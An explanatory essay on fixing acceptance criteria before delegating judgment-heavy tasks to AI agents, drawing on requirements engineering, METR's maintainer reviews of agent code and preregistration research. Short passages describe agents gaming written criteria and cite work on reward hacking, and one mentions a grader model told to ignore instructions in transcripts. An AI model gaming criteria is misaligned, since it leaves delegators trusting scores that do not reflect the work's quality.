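# Acceptance criteria fixed before delegating judgment-heavy tasks to AI agents

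## What are acceptance criteria, and what makes a task judgment-heavy?

Acceptance criteria are conditions, written before the work starts, that a result must meet for someone to accept it. Software engineers write them into specifications, scientists do something similar when they register a study plan before collecting data, and public authorities publish them when they invite bids. People who delegate work to AI agents now have to write them too. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, to carry out a task over many steps and returns a finished piece of work. The delegator is the person or organisation that assigns the task and decides whether to accept the result. The delegator can run tests on a program, but needs some other basis for accepting or rejecting a memo, a design or a legal draft.

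Take a small museum that has always let people in free. Its director asks an agent for a two-page memo on whether to start charging for entry. The question is an ordinary one. In the survey of 344 British museums behind AIM's *Research into admissions pricing policy in museums and its impact* (2023), which the Association of Independent Museums and its partners commissioned, 51% charged for general admission and 36% charged nothing at all. The board of trustees typically decides, on a recommendation from senior management. A bare request would be:

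> Write a two-page memo for our trustees on whether we should start charging for entry.

The director could send the same request with a few criteria attached:

> We will judge the memo on four points.
> 1. It recommends one course of action and gives the strongest reason against it.
> 2. It contains no invented figures. Every number comes from our records or a named source, or is labelled "estimate".
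> 3. It compares us with at least three places that resemble us in size, length of visit and audience, and explains the choice of places.
> 4. It weighs the effect on income and the effect on local people who now drop in for free with equal care.

The first point rules out a survey of pros and cons that recommends nothing, which an agent could reasonably return if it had only the bare request. The fourth addresses a harder problem, which is that an agent can't learn from public sources how much these trustees care about the person who comes in for ten minutes at lunchtime. Those sources do show the general pattern. AIM reports that museums that go from free entry to charging typically gain income and lose visitors, mainly because people stop making fleeting visits.

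Agents fill these gaps by inferring the standard from the available context. According to *Define good before judgment-heavy work*, a practitioner's note on working with agents, this often works for routine edits but fails when the user has a standard readily in mind that the agent can hardly guess. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating governance work in companies, makes the same point with the request "Review an architecture", which is too broad for anyone to assess. It replaces this with a request to evaluate a submitted design against stated network and recovery requirements, keep unresolved conditions visible and return a supported verdict. It also recommends that the delegator decide beforehand what the agent should do when information is missing. The museum's director might add a line saying what to do if the records don't show how much free visitors now donate.

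### The parts of a criteria list

The standard definition of acceptance criteria comes from software. *SWE-034*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, takes its definition from an international vocabulary, which describes them as the criteria a system or component must satisfy for a user, customer or other authorised body to accept it. Under the handbook's guidance, developers and customers agree on the criteria early, rank them by importance, set an acceptable range, and plan who will do each check and how. For work by an AI agent, a usable list has roughly the same parts: the criteria, a weight or gate for each, the evidence the agent must supply, a grader, and a point when the delegator fixes the list.

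A presence-based criterion is met when the work contains something, such as a stated fact or a disclaimer. An absence-based criterion is met when the work avoids a fault, such as a false claim or padding. In the medical examples from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "The response discusses treatment options for X" is presence-based, and "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" is absence-based. The type depends only on the criterion's wording. Under the rules in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), "correctly states that X" is presence-based because it concerns one required fact, while an item that mixes a demand with a prohibition is absence-based. In the museum's list, the ban on invented figures is absence-based. To check it, a grader has to go through every number in the memo, whereas a grader looking for a recommendation can stop after finding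 one.

A list of criteria, often weighted, against which someone scores a piece of work is a rubric. (Teachers usually reserve the word for lists that also describe each level of quality; in AI research a plain list of yes-or-no items will do.) The usual score is a weighted average,

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 if not. Suppose the director gives the four points weights of 3, 2, 2 and 3 and accepts any memo that scores at least 0.7. A memo with an invented visitor figure that does everything else right scores 0.8 and passes. If the director doesn't want that, the simplest remedy is to make the ban on invented figures a gate, a criterion that the work must meet whatever it scores on the others. A heavier weight can have the same effect. With a weight of 4 on the ban, the same memo scores 8 out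 of 12, about 0.67, and fails. But that result depends on the rest of the list. If the director later adds a fifth point with a weight of 3 and the memo meets it, the score rises to 11 out of 15, about 0.73, and the invented figure gets through again. A gate would still stop it.

Evidence lets someone other than the agent see whether the work meets a criterion. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, divides a delegated coding job into the task with its success criteria, the agent's authority, the work package it returns, and the acceptance context, meaning who reviews the work and against what. The work package includes both the product and the evidence, which covers the files the agent changed, the commands it ran, and the limitations it knows of. For the memo, the equivalent might be a sheet that traces each figure to a page in the accounts.

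The grader is the person or AI model that applies the criteria to the work, though ordinary software can do part of the job. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tags each criterion as either one that a program can check against a known target or a "fuzzy" one that requires an understanding of language. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division for assistants that handle email. Programs first check whom the assistant wrote to and whether a private detail appears in anything an outsider could read. A model then judges criteria written in plain words, such as a requirement that a man's manager learn nothing about another person's health. A failure in either set of checks counts. The model is also instructed to treat the assistant's transcript as untrusted evidence and not to follow any instructions in it.

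In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026), the contract for an agent's work fixes three things before the agent begins: the version of the checking procedure, the evidence that goes into it and the threshold for passing. Whether the work is finished then depends on a condition that others can inspect rather than on the model's own judgment, though that condition is only as good as the check. Criteria fixed in advance can still be revised. NASA lets projects review their criteria as they come to understand the system better, and *Define good before judgment-heavy work* warns against specifying exploratory work too closely before anyone knows what it will involve.

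### Three uses of the same list

Acceptance criteria let the delegator tell the agent what they want, which is their most obvious use. They also commit the delegator to a standard and give the grader something definite to check. One criterion can serve these uses unequally, though people tend to conflate them. "No longer than two pages" is easy to check but gives the agent almost no guidance on how to write a good memo. "A sceptical trustee would find it fair" gives the agent a good deal of guidance, but the grader still faces much the same difficulty in judging the memo. Even if the delegator kept the criteria from the agent, they would still bind the delegator and help the grader.

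Commitment is the least familiar of the three, and contract law shows why it matters. General Motors rejected the aluminium siding on a factory extension in Indiana because the finish did not look uniform in bright sunlight from an acute angle. The contract left the decision on acceptability "strictly with the Owner". The subcontractor sued for the unpaid $23,000 and won, and Posner (1983) upheld the verdict on appeal in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc*. A court normally asks whether a reasonable buyer would have been satisfied if other knowledgeable people can judge the quality of the work. For contracts that concern personal taste, such as one for a portrait, the buyer's dissatisfaction only has to be honest. The parties can agree to a different standard if they make that clear.

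An AI agent cannot sue for its fee, so nothing of this kind protects it from a fickle delegator. The commitment more likely protects the delegator, or whoever relies on the delegator's decision. A director who privately wants to charge will probably think a memo is well argued if it recommends charging. If the director has already written down that the memo must give the strongest reason against its own recommendation, a trustee can point to that requirement.

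### What makes a task judgment-heavy

A task is judgment-heavy when no test or answer key can settle whether its result is acceptable, so competent people must weigh several qualities and may disagree. A sum is not judgment-heavy, because anyone can check it by doing it again. If the delegator has written tests for what a program should do, running them settles whether it does that.

Psychologists who study groups make a related distinction. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) separate "intellective" tasks, which have an objectively correct answer, from "judgment" tasks, where people choose on subjective grounds. A Sudoku puzzle is intellective. Their example of a judgment task is predicting how a larger group of Americans would rate some slogans and images. Researchers can collect those ratings and use them as an answer key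 of sorts, but the museum memo has no answer key. Demonstrability, another idea from the same field, may fit better. *The more the merrier* explains that a problem has high demonstrability if people who failed to solve it are still likely to recognise a correct solution when someone else proposes one. A completed Sudoku grid convinces everybody, whereas two careful trustees can read the same memo and disagree about whether it got the answer right.

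A single task can have some parts that need judgment and others that can be checked objectively. A program that passes its tests can still have confusing names and a clumsy structure, and the memo contains visitor numbers that are either right or wrong. "Judgment-heavy" also doesn't mean "a matter of taste", because other knowledgeable people can usually assess the work, and their reasons count even though they won't always agree. In Posner's terms, most such work is closer to the factory siding than to the portrait.

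*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents or people that covers how to divide the work, choose who does it, limit their permissions, monitor them and confirm completion. Two of the eleven task characteristics it lists describe what makes acceptance difficult. Verifiability concerns how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome, and is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. Subjectivity is the extent to which success is a matter of preference rather than objective fact; the paper's example is "design a compelling logo".

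A task can be hard to verify without depending on anyone's preferences. Whether an entry charge will cut visits by a fifth over five years is a question of fact, but nobody can verify the answer when the memo arrives. A logo takes a few seconds to look at, but judging it is difficult because it depends on preference. The museum memo is difficult in both ways, because it depends on a forecast and on how the trustees value open access against income. AIM advises museums to let their institutional values inform their prices, which implies that calculation alone won't produce the answer.

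### Splitting the task until each part can be checked

For work that is hard to verify, Tomašev and colleagues propose contract-first decomposition, in which the delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the output is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece can be verified with an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. Before work starts, the delegator also states what evidence will count, and an agent that cannot supply it must decline the job. In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that whoever divides up a task has to plan how to demonstrate completion as well as how to do the work.

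Much of the museum memo can be checked this way. The director can compare last year's visitor count with the records and confirm the entry prices at similar museums on their websites. Anyone can redo the calculation of how many paying visitors would cover the cost of a ticket desk. If the agent returned these separately, the director would have much less to take on trust.

The recommendation to keep dividing tasks has a difficulty. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on organising AI agents for scientific discovery, gives formal conditions for making it work. Acceptance can pass from the parts to the whole if every split comes with a suitable way to combine the accepted parts, called a merge rule. The splitting is certain to end if each task has a rank, a whole number of zero or more, and every split produces finitely many pieces of lower rank than the task they came from. A task of rank 5 can then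 lead to a chain of at most six tasks, including itself. Without some quantity that falls at each step, the splitting may never end, so the delegator needs a budget or another stopping rule.

Neither condition is easy to meet for the recommendation. Suppose the director splits "should we charge?" into "what are the reasons for?", "what are the reasons against?" and "which are weightier?". The last question is about as subjective as the original, so the split has not reduced the subjectivity. The merge rule is just as hard to find. A memo can have accurate figures, fair comparisons and correct arithmetic and still be poor because it spends a page on ticket software and one line on the families who would stop coming. Checking each section separately would miss this fault, because it lies in the proportions. The director could sensibly add a criterion that the memo give each consideration its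 due space, but that criterion applies to the whole memo and requires the same judgment that the splitting was meant to remove.

Tomašev and colleagues expect highly subjective tasks to need a human who specifies values and gives feedback over several rounds. They accept that graders may disagree even with precise rubrics, and they suggest panels of human experts or AI agents to resolve disputes. Their framework therefore allows for judgment, even though the rule of splitting tasks until every part is verifiable, read strictly, would exclude it.

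Overall judgment means assessing the work as a whole, without adding up scores on separate criteria. Comparative judgment means choosing the better of two pieces of work, so the director might ask for two memos and keep one. Neither method breaks the work into parts, so an assessor using either can notice a fault of proportion that no listed criterion covers. But the assessor has told the agent little in advance, and can change standards from one memo to the next without anyone noticing, including the assessor.

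### What the case for written criteria depends on

How far a delegator should rely on a list of criteria depends partly on how much of an expert's judgment anyone can write down in advance. An experienced museum director may recognize a good memo on sight but be able to state only some of the reasons, and may think of others only when reading a draft. This change in a person's criteria from looking at actual results is called criteria drift. If the drift is large, a list written before the work began will miss things that the delegator turns out to care about.

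It also depends on what happens when an agent works to meet the criteria. One danger is gaming, which means raising the score on the written criteria without improving the quality they stand for, or even while lowering it. An agent could satisfy the museum's third point by choosing three museums that favour its recommendation and giving a plausible reason for the choice. Another danger is narrowing, the loss of effort or variety in whatever the written criteria leave out, which can happen without any trickery. AIM points out that museums that don't charge bring in money from shops, events and donations, but a memo could do well on all four of the director's points without mentioning any of these sources.

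## What does software engineering show about writing down what is wanted?

A customer who commissions software usually has to describe it before anyone has built it, and a developer who delivers what was described has a good claim to be paid. Software engineers have therefore spent decades on how to write these descriptions, which they call requirements specifications. Unlike the museum director, they can also check much of what a program does by running it, so if written criteria work well anywhere, they should work in software.

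*Systems and software engineering — Life cycle processes — Requirements engineering* (2018), the ISO/IEC/IEEE international standard usually known by its number, 29148, defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need along with the constraints and conditions on it. Functional requirements cover what a system takes in, does and puts out, for example that a cash machine must refuse a withdrawal larger than the balance. Quality requirements, which cause most of the trouble, cover how well the system does this, including how fast, how reliably and how easily for the user. The museum director's list mixes the two. "Recommends one course of action" is close to a functional requirement, while weighing two effects "with equal care" is a matter of quality.

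### The properties of a good requirement

*UOOR* (2025), a paper on methods for writing requirements, lists ten properties that a requirement should have under the standard. The most relevant to acceptance are that it should be unambiguous, complete and verifiable. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) explains them in its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023). A requirement is unambiguous if all its intended readers can interpret it in only one way, and complete if it describes enough to meet the need it came from. It is verifiable if its wording lets someone show, to the satisfaction of whoever approves the work, that the system meets it.

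That last definition again relies on the approver's judgment, much as General Motors did when it reserved the decision on its siding to the owner. *UOOR* found little guidance in the standard on how to make a requirement verifiable, beyond the remark that measurable requirements are easier to verify.

*Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) draws on the standard's language rules, which include avoiding subjective terms such as "user friendly" and "easy to use". INCOSE's list of vague words to avoid includes "adequate", "reasonable", "sufficient" and "appropriate". These words are hard to avoid. In its own guide, INCOSE asks for an "appropriate" amount of detail and for statements that "sufficiently" describe what is needed. This breaks no rule, because the guide is not itself a requirement, but INCOSE apparently had no more exact word for what it meant.

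A requirement can be well formed and still be wrong. The standard separates requirements verification, which confirms that the requirements are well formed, from requirements validation, which confirms that they define the system the stakeholders intend. "The memo shall contain between 800 and 1,000 words" would do well on verification, which a director can carry out alone, but validating it requires asking the trustees whether it describes the memo they want.

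### Turning "easy to use" into a measurement

The usual remedy for a vague requirement is a fit criterion, an idea that *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) credits to Robertson and Robertson. The Atlantic Systems Guild's *Volere Template* (2003), a widely copied outline for specifications, describes it as an objective measure of what the requirement means. If nobody can find one, according to the template, the requirement is ambiguous or people don't yet understand it. *Fit Criteria and Rationale*, a chapter of the textbook *Mastering the Requirements Process*, gives the example of a rope "of a suitable size", a requirement that nobody can test until it is replaced with measurements such as two metres long and two centimetres thick.

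Some qualities are easy to quantify. Glinz (2008) notes that "fast" can become "under half a second" once the customer agrees to name a figure, but that no single metric captures "user friendly". The standard solution, which ACCU's *How to Quantify Quality* recommends, is to split such a quality into dimensions and look for a scale for each.

Lauesen and Younessi (1998), in *Six Styles for Usability Requirements*, did this for a cash machine. They started from the complaint that practitioners often end up writing only that the system "shall be easy to use". To replace this, they chose the tasks that mattered most to the bank, the groups of customers who would do them, and a level of performance for each group:

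- Customers who have used other banks' machines withdraw a preset amount at the first attempt in two minutes on average.
- Of customers who have never used a cash machine, 90% manage the same withdrawal within four minutes.
- Experienced customers take 30 seconds on average.
- When the machine rejects a transaction, the customer can explain the cause and the remedy in 90% of cases.

They then described a laboratory test in which ten people with experience of other machines and ten without try the tasks, with no more help than they would get on the street. Nine of the ten beginners must finish in time.

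This is far better than "easy to use", since a developer can aim at it and a customer can hold the developer to it. But each step of the conversion loses something. An average of two minutes allows for nine people who take one minute and a tenth who takes eleven. The sample of ten also represents all beginners poorly, as Lauesen and Younessi acknowledge. If a share p of all beginners can manage the withdrawal, the chance that at least nine out of ten do so in the test is 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰. A machine that exactly meets the 90% requirement therefore fails the test about 26% of the time, and one that only 70% of beginners can use passes about 15% of the time. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* similarly objects that some published fit criteria take percentages over unbounded sets. "90% of beginners" includes people who have not yet used the machine, so no finite test can establish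 whether the requirement is met.

A larger loss is that the figures cover only the tasks someone thought to list and don't measure whether customers like the machine. Lauesen and Younessi suggest a separate requirement that 80% of customers find the machine pleasant and helpful and 60% would recommend it to friends. The bank can't check this until the machine has been in use for some time. The results may also conflict with the other measures, since Lauesen and Younessi had seen users report high satisfaction with a system that was plainly slow and confusing.

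According to *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, Robertson and Robertson hold that the fit criterion is the requirement. If they are right, nothing has been lost. That is plausible for a rope, but for the cash machine it is more convincing to treat the numbers as evidence of something the bank wanted before anyone chose them. The Volere method allows for this, because the card Robertson describes for recording a requirement includes a plain description and a rationale as well as the fit criterion. A developer or tester can therefore go back to the purpose when the number gives an odd result.

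Lauesen and Younessi also cite experiments in which about half of the problems that usability experts predicted were false alarms, and the experts missed about half of the real ones. Checking a design against good written guidelines found only about a quarter of the real defects. Lauesen and Younessi therefore suggest that a contract can specify the process when it can't specify the result. For instance, it can require the developer to build three prototypes in turn, test each with users and correct the worst defects. They think this is often the best requirement available, partly because suppliers will agree to it. A museum director could do something similar by requiring the agent to submit an outline and a draft for a trustee to read.

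### Tests written before the code

For functional requirements, engineers can go further and turn the criteria into tests. One example criterion in GSA's *Requirements & Criteria*, a US government guide to running software projects, limits submissions from the same internet address to three within 30 minutes. A test for this would submit a form four times and check that the website accepts the first three submissions and refuses the fourth. Many teams write such a test before anyone writes the code. The test fails at first because the feature doesn't exist, and the programmer works until it passes.

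Writing the test early exposes gaps in the criterion. To test what happens in the thirty-first minute, the developer has to know whether the half hour runs from the first submission or restarts with each new one. The wording doesn't specify this, but the developer can easily ask the customer at that point. The test won't expose a problem that nobody thinks of, though. If everyone in a public library shares one internet address, a website that passes the test could still turn away the fourth person who tries to fill in the form.

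Every test also needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one, which testers call an oracle. The form has an easy one, but for some outputs nobody can state mechanically what would be correct. This is called the test oracle problem. It arises when a program works out something that no one knows yet, such as next year's visits to a museum at a new price. Testers then often settle for partial checks, which might include confirming that the forecast falls as the price rises, but a program could pass that check and still be wrong by half. The problem also arises when the output is prose. *Research Update*, published in August 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a program's documentation, which is hard to test automatically because it is mostly ordinary language with no fixed structure.

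To see how much such untested qualities matter, METR gave 18 real tasks from two open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored the results with tests by the projects' own developers. The agent passed on 38% of attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was fit to go into the project as it stood. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. They needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on a typical task from scratch. Faults outside the core function were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed, so passing was little indication of whether a change had such faults. However, the staff reviewed only four passing changes, and they were not the people who run the projects.

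### Changes that passed and maintainers refused

In March 2026 Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR published a larger comparison, this time with real maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent sees the report and the existing code but not the tests. Its change has to pass tests that failed before the fix, without breaking any that already passed.

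METR had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It asked them to accept each change or request revisions, as they would in normal work, and to give the main reason for any refusal. It didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a given change, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style.

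Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then expressed every score as a share of that baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with about 35 points before it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The gap also varied by project and was about 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest.

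Many refusals concerned code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some changes broke other parts of the program, and some did not properly fix the reported problem, although they had passed tests written to check that. The tests were therefore too loose even for checking whether the code worked, which was their purpose.

The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, on old problems, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The agents were also at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and could not revise it after feedback, as a human contributor normally would. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting might close much of it. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. METR found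 only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time.

The 68% matters as much as the gap, because it means experienced maintainers turned down nearly a third of the work that their own projects had accepted. Some of these rejections probably come from the artificial setting, and the maintainers rated most of the human changes at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Still, a delegator who relies on overall judgment instead of tests can get a different verdict on the same work on another day.

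One response is to write down more of the maintainers' standards. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, maintainers supply weighted criteria for correctness, design and thoroughness. Some criteria are mandatory, and a solution that misses one scores zero. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are averages over weighted criteria on larger tasks, so they don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed.

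### Tests that reject good work

OpenAI found the opposite fault in the same benchmark. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for things the description did not specify.

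One problem came from a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user wanted the diagrams to show the data types the programmer had declared. The developer who originally fixed this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The user's report doesn't mention the name, so an agent could solve the problem, call its function something else and fail before the tests had checked any diagrams. Requiring the name breaks INCOSE's rule against stating how to build something unless there is a reason to constrain the design. Another problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The agent received a description of one fault but had to pass tests for all three.

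A model that saw the published answer in training could also pass an over-strict test that a good engineer without that knowledge would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In its reasoning on one of them, it referred to a later release of the software that introduced the option the tests required.

These findings suggest that METR's 24-point gap between tests and maintainers may be somewhat too large. METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would refuse. It supported this by checking 31 failed changes on 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one problem. OpenAI's figures suggest that wrongful rejections may be more common than that, at least among the hard problems. The finding that maintainers refused about half the passing changes doesn't depend on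 this assumption.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, with some tests requiring the exact class names used in the original code. OpenAI's reviewers found that some tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The human reviewers chose this second fault as the main one for 9.4% of all tasks.

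The tests have these faults partly because nobody wrote them as general acceptance criteria. OpenAI points out that developers wrote them to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. Tests written as acceptance criteria would probably do better. But three experts had already reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified to remove such faults, and many remained.

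Criteria can be too loose and too strict at once because people tend to write them with one solution in mind. They leave out what they take for granted, such as readable code, and include details that merely happen to be true of the solution they are picturing. Adding more criteria of the same kind can reduce the first fault but worsen the second. The museum director's third point, which requires a comparison with at least three similar places, has both faults. It allows a self-serving choice of museums, and it would fail a memo that covered only two museums and explained that no others were really comparable.

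## What does preregistration show about committing before the results are seen?

A delegator who distrusts written criteria can read the draft before deciding what a good one needed. Scientists have long had the same freedom with their data. A researcher testing a drug can look at the results before deciding which patients to count, which symptom to track and which statistical test to use. Many researchers now give up this freedom through preregistration, putting a study's plan on record before collecting the data. The main reason is arithmetical, and it applies to memos as well as drug trials.

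### How choosing afterwards produces a pass

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore passes a single test about one time in twenty. If a researcher runs ten independent tests on it, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a paper then reports only the successful test, readers can't tell that the other nine were run.

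This practice is known as p-hacking, after the p-value that measures significance. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, recall the case of Brian Wansink, whose laboratory at Cornell reported that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often re-sliced its data until it found a significant result. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers, and Wansink resigned. But p-hacking doesn't require bad faith. Even a researcher who runs only one test gains an unfair advantage if they chose that test based on a look at the data.

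Suppose a worthless draft of the museum memo has a 20% chance of meeting any one reasonable standard, such as a clear structure or good use of figures. If the director fixes one standard beforehand, the draft has a 20% chance of passing. If the director reads the draft first and can then choose any of ten independent standards, the chance that it meets at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same freedom helps a director who wants to reject a good draft. If the draft has an 80% chance of meeting each standard, the chance that it fails at least one of the ten is also about 89%.

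89% is probably too high because real standards overlap. A clearly structured memo, for example, also tends to be easy to follow. The true figure is at least 20%, and would be that low only if all ten standards always produced the same verdict.

### What researchers put on record

AsPredicted, a website for registering studies, has a short form, which Thomas and colleagues reproduce. Researchers use it to state whether any data exist yet, what they expect to find, how they will measure it and which conditions they will compare. They also state which analysis they will use to answer the question, which cases they will leave out and how many they will collect in total.

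If the museum tested a £5 charge on ten Saturdays chosen at random from twenty, it might write in its plan that it expects fewer visitors on the charging days, will count them at the door, and will exclude any day when snow closes the building. Without the snow rule, someone who opposed charging could decide in the spring, after seeing the counts, whether to include a snowy Saturday.

In the Psychonomic Society's *Arguments for Preregistering Psychology Research*, an editor of the journal *Psychological Science* describes a preregistration as just a time-stamped record that nobody can alter. No one has to approve it, whereas a registered report is reviewed before the researchers collect any data. They send a journal their introduction and methods, and reviewers criticise the plan while it can still change. The journal then promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers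 follow the plan.

Both forms let researchers explore. If visitor numbers hold steady on charging days but museum shop sales collapse, the researchers can report the collapse as long as they label it exploratory. Another study would then need to test it, because they might have noticed any of dozens of patterns. Nosek and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, see separating planned from unplanned work as the main benefit, because it reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice themselves using. They add that planning takes practice, and that reporting both the plan and what actually happened takes judgment.

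A delegator can keep the same two columns. The director scores the memo against the list and separately notes anything else that seems good or bad about it. Whether such a note should ever change the list is a separate question.

### Experiments on committing first

Hiring is the closest parallel to a delegator's decision. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, ran three studies in which participants assessed male and female applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs. Participants redefined what the job required to match the credentials of the applicant of the favoured gender, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. For police chief, one of the jobs in this line of research, an evaluator could plausibly put either toughness or communication skills first. When participants committed to their criteria before learning each applicant's gender,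 the discrimination disappeared.

*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reports that evaluators who shifted their criteria also tended to think themselves more objective. A delegator therefore can't rely on noticing when their own criteria shift. But committing early only stops an evaluator from bending the criteria towards a particular candidate. An evaluator who believes that police work is for men can still write "toughness" on the list before seeing anyone, and then apply it consistently.

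Tierney and colleagues also report a larger experiment by Charles Ebersole on how people judge evidence. Parents and people who expected to become parents read about two studies comparing day care with care at home. One study assigned children at random and the other matched similar children statistically, and the two reached opposite conclusions. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned the results. Participants who didn't commit in advance tended to reject the method and findings of whichever study contradicted what they already believed about child care, but this bias disappeared among those who did.

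The experiment also separated what people believed from what they wanted to be true. Some participants thought care at home was better for children but used day care, or planned to, so they presumably hoped to learn that day care was just as good. Their judgments followed their beliefs rather than their hopes, which contradicts an earlier and much smaller study. If this holds for delegators, a museum director who expects charging to work is a greater risk than one who only hopes it will.

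Judging a method by its results is sometimes reasonable, as Tierney and colleagues acknowledge. If a memo forecasts that a £15 charge will double the number of visitors, the director has good reason to doubt the forecasting method, even without finding an error in it. A strict commitment to judge only the method would prevent the director from using that information. The director can still use some of it by setting a plausibility check in advance, such as requiring the memo to explain any forecast far outside what similar museums have seen.

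### Heart trials and psychology papers

These experiments can support a causal claim because the researchers controlled who committed and when. The best-known figures on preregistration come from observational comparisons, which leave more room for other explanations.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier researchers had registered their trials in advance, and nearly a quarter of their papers didn't specify a main outcome. All the later researchers had registered theirs on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database that requires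 them to declare the main outcome beforehand.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers could have picked the main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the twelve include the two trials that succeeded on their registered main outcome. That is close to the rate before registration. It shows how much freedom to choose the later researchers had given up, but it doesn't prove that the earlier ones had used that freedom.

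Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for an added treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of the trials. Kaplan and Irvin found evidence against some other explanations. For instance, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods. But they conclude that they couldn't determine from their design whether registration caused the fall.

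In psychology, *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists test. Researchers often design studies to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so even if every hypothesis were true, only about 80% of such studies would support it.

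But committing early can't explain the whole gap between 96% and 44%. A registered report also obliges the journal to publish failures, which might otherwise go unpublished, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the difference.

Preregistration without the journal's promise has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024), another comparison of psychology papers, found that preregistered studies had better statistical power, or a better chance of detecting real effects. It found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking.

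### Vague plans and undeclared changes

One likely reason is that many plans commit the researcher to very little. *Absolutely Maybe*, a blog hosted by PLOS, reports that Abel Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking in randomised economics trials. Registered trials looked no better than unregistered ones, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to show less p-hacking. A researcher who registers only "we will measure wellbeing" can still choose the questionnaire, the date and the group of people afterwards. Similarly, a director whose only criterion is "the memo must be balanced" can decide what counts as balanced after reading the memo.

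Researchers also depart from clear plans. For *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a team at Oxford read every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared the outcomes in each paper with those specified beforehand. The team counted declared changes as correct reporting, because researchers often have good reasons to change outcomes. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. On average, each paper also added 5.4 new outcomes without saying that they were new.

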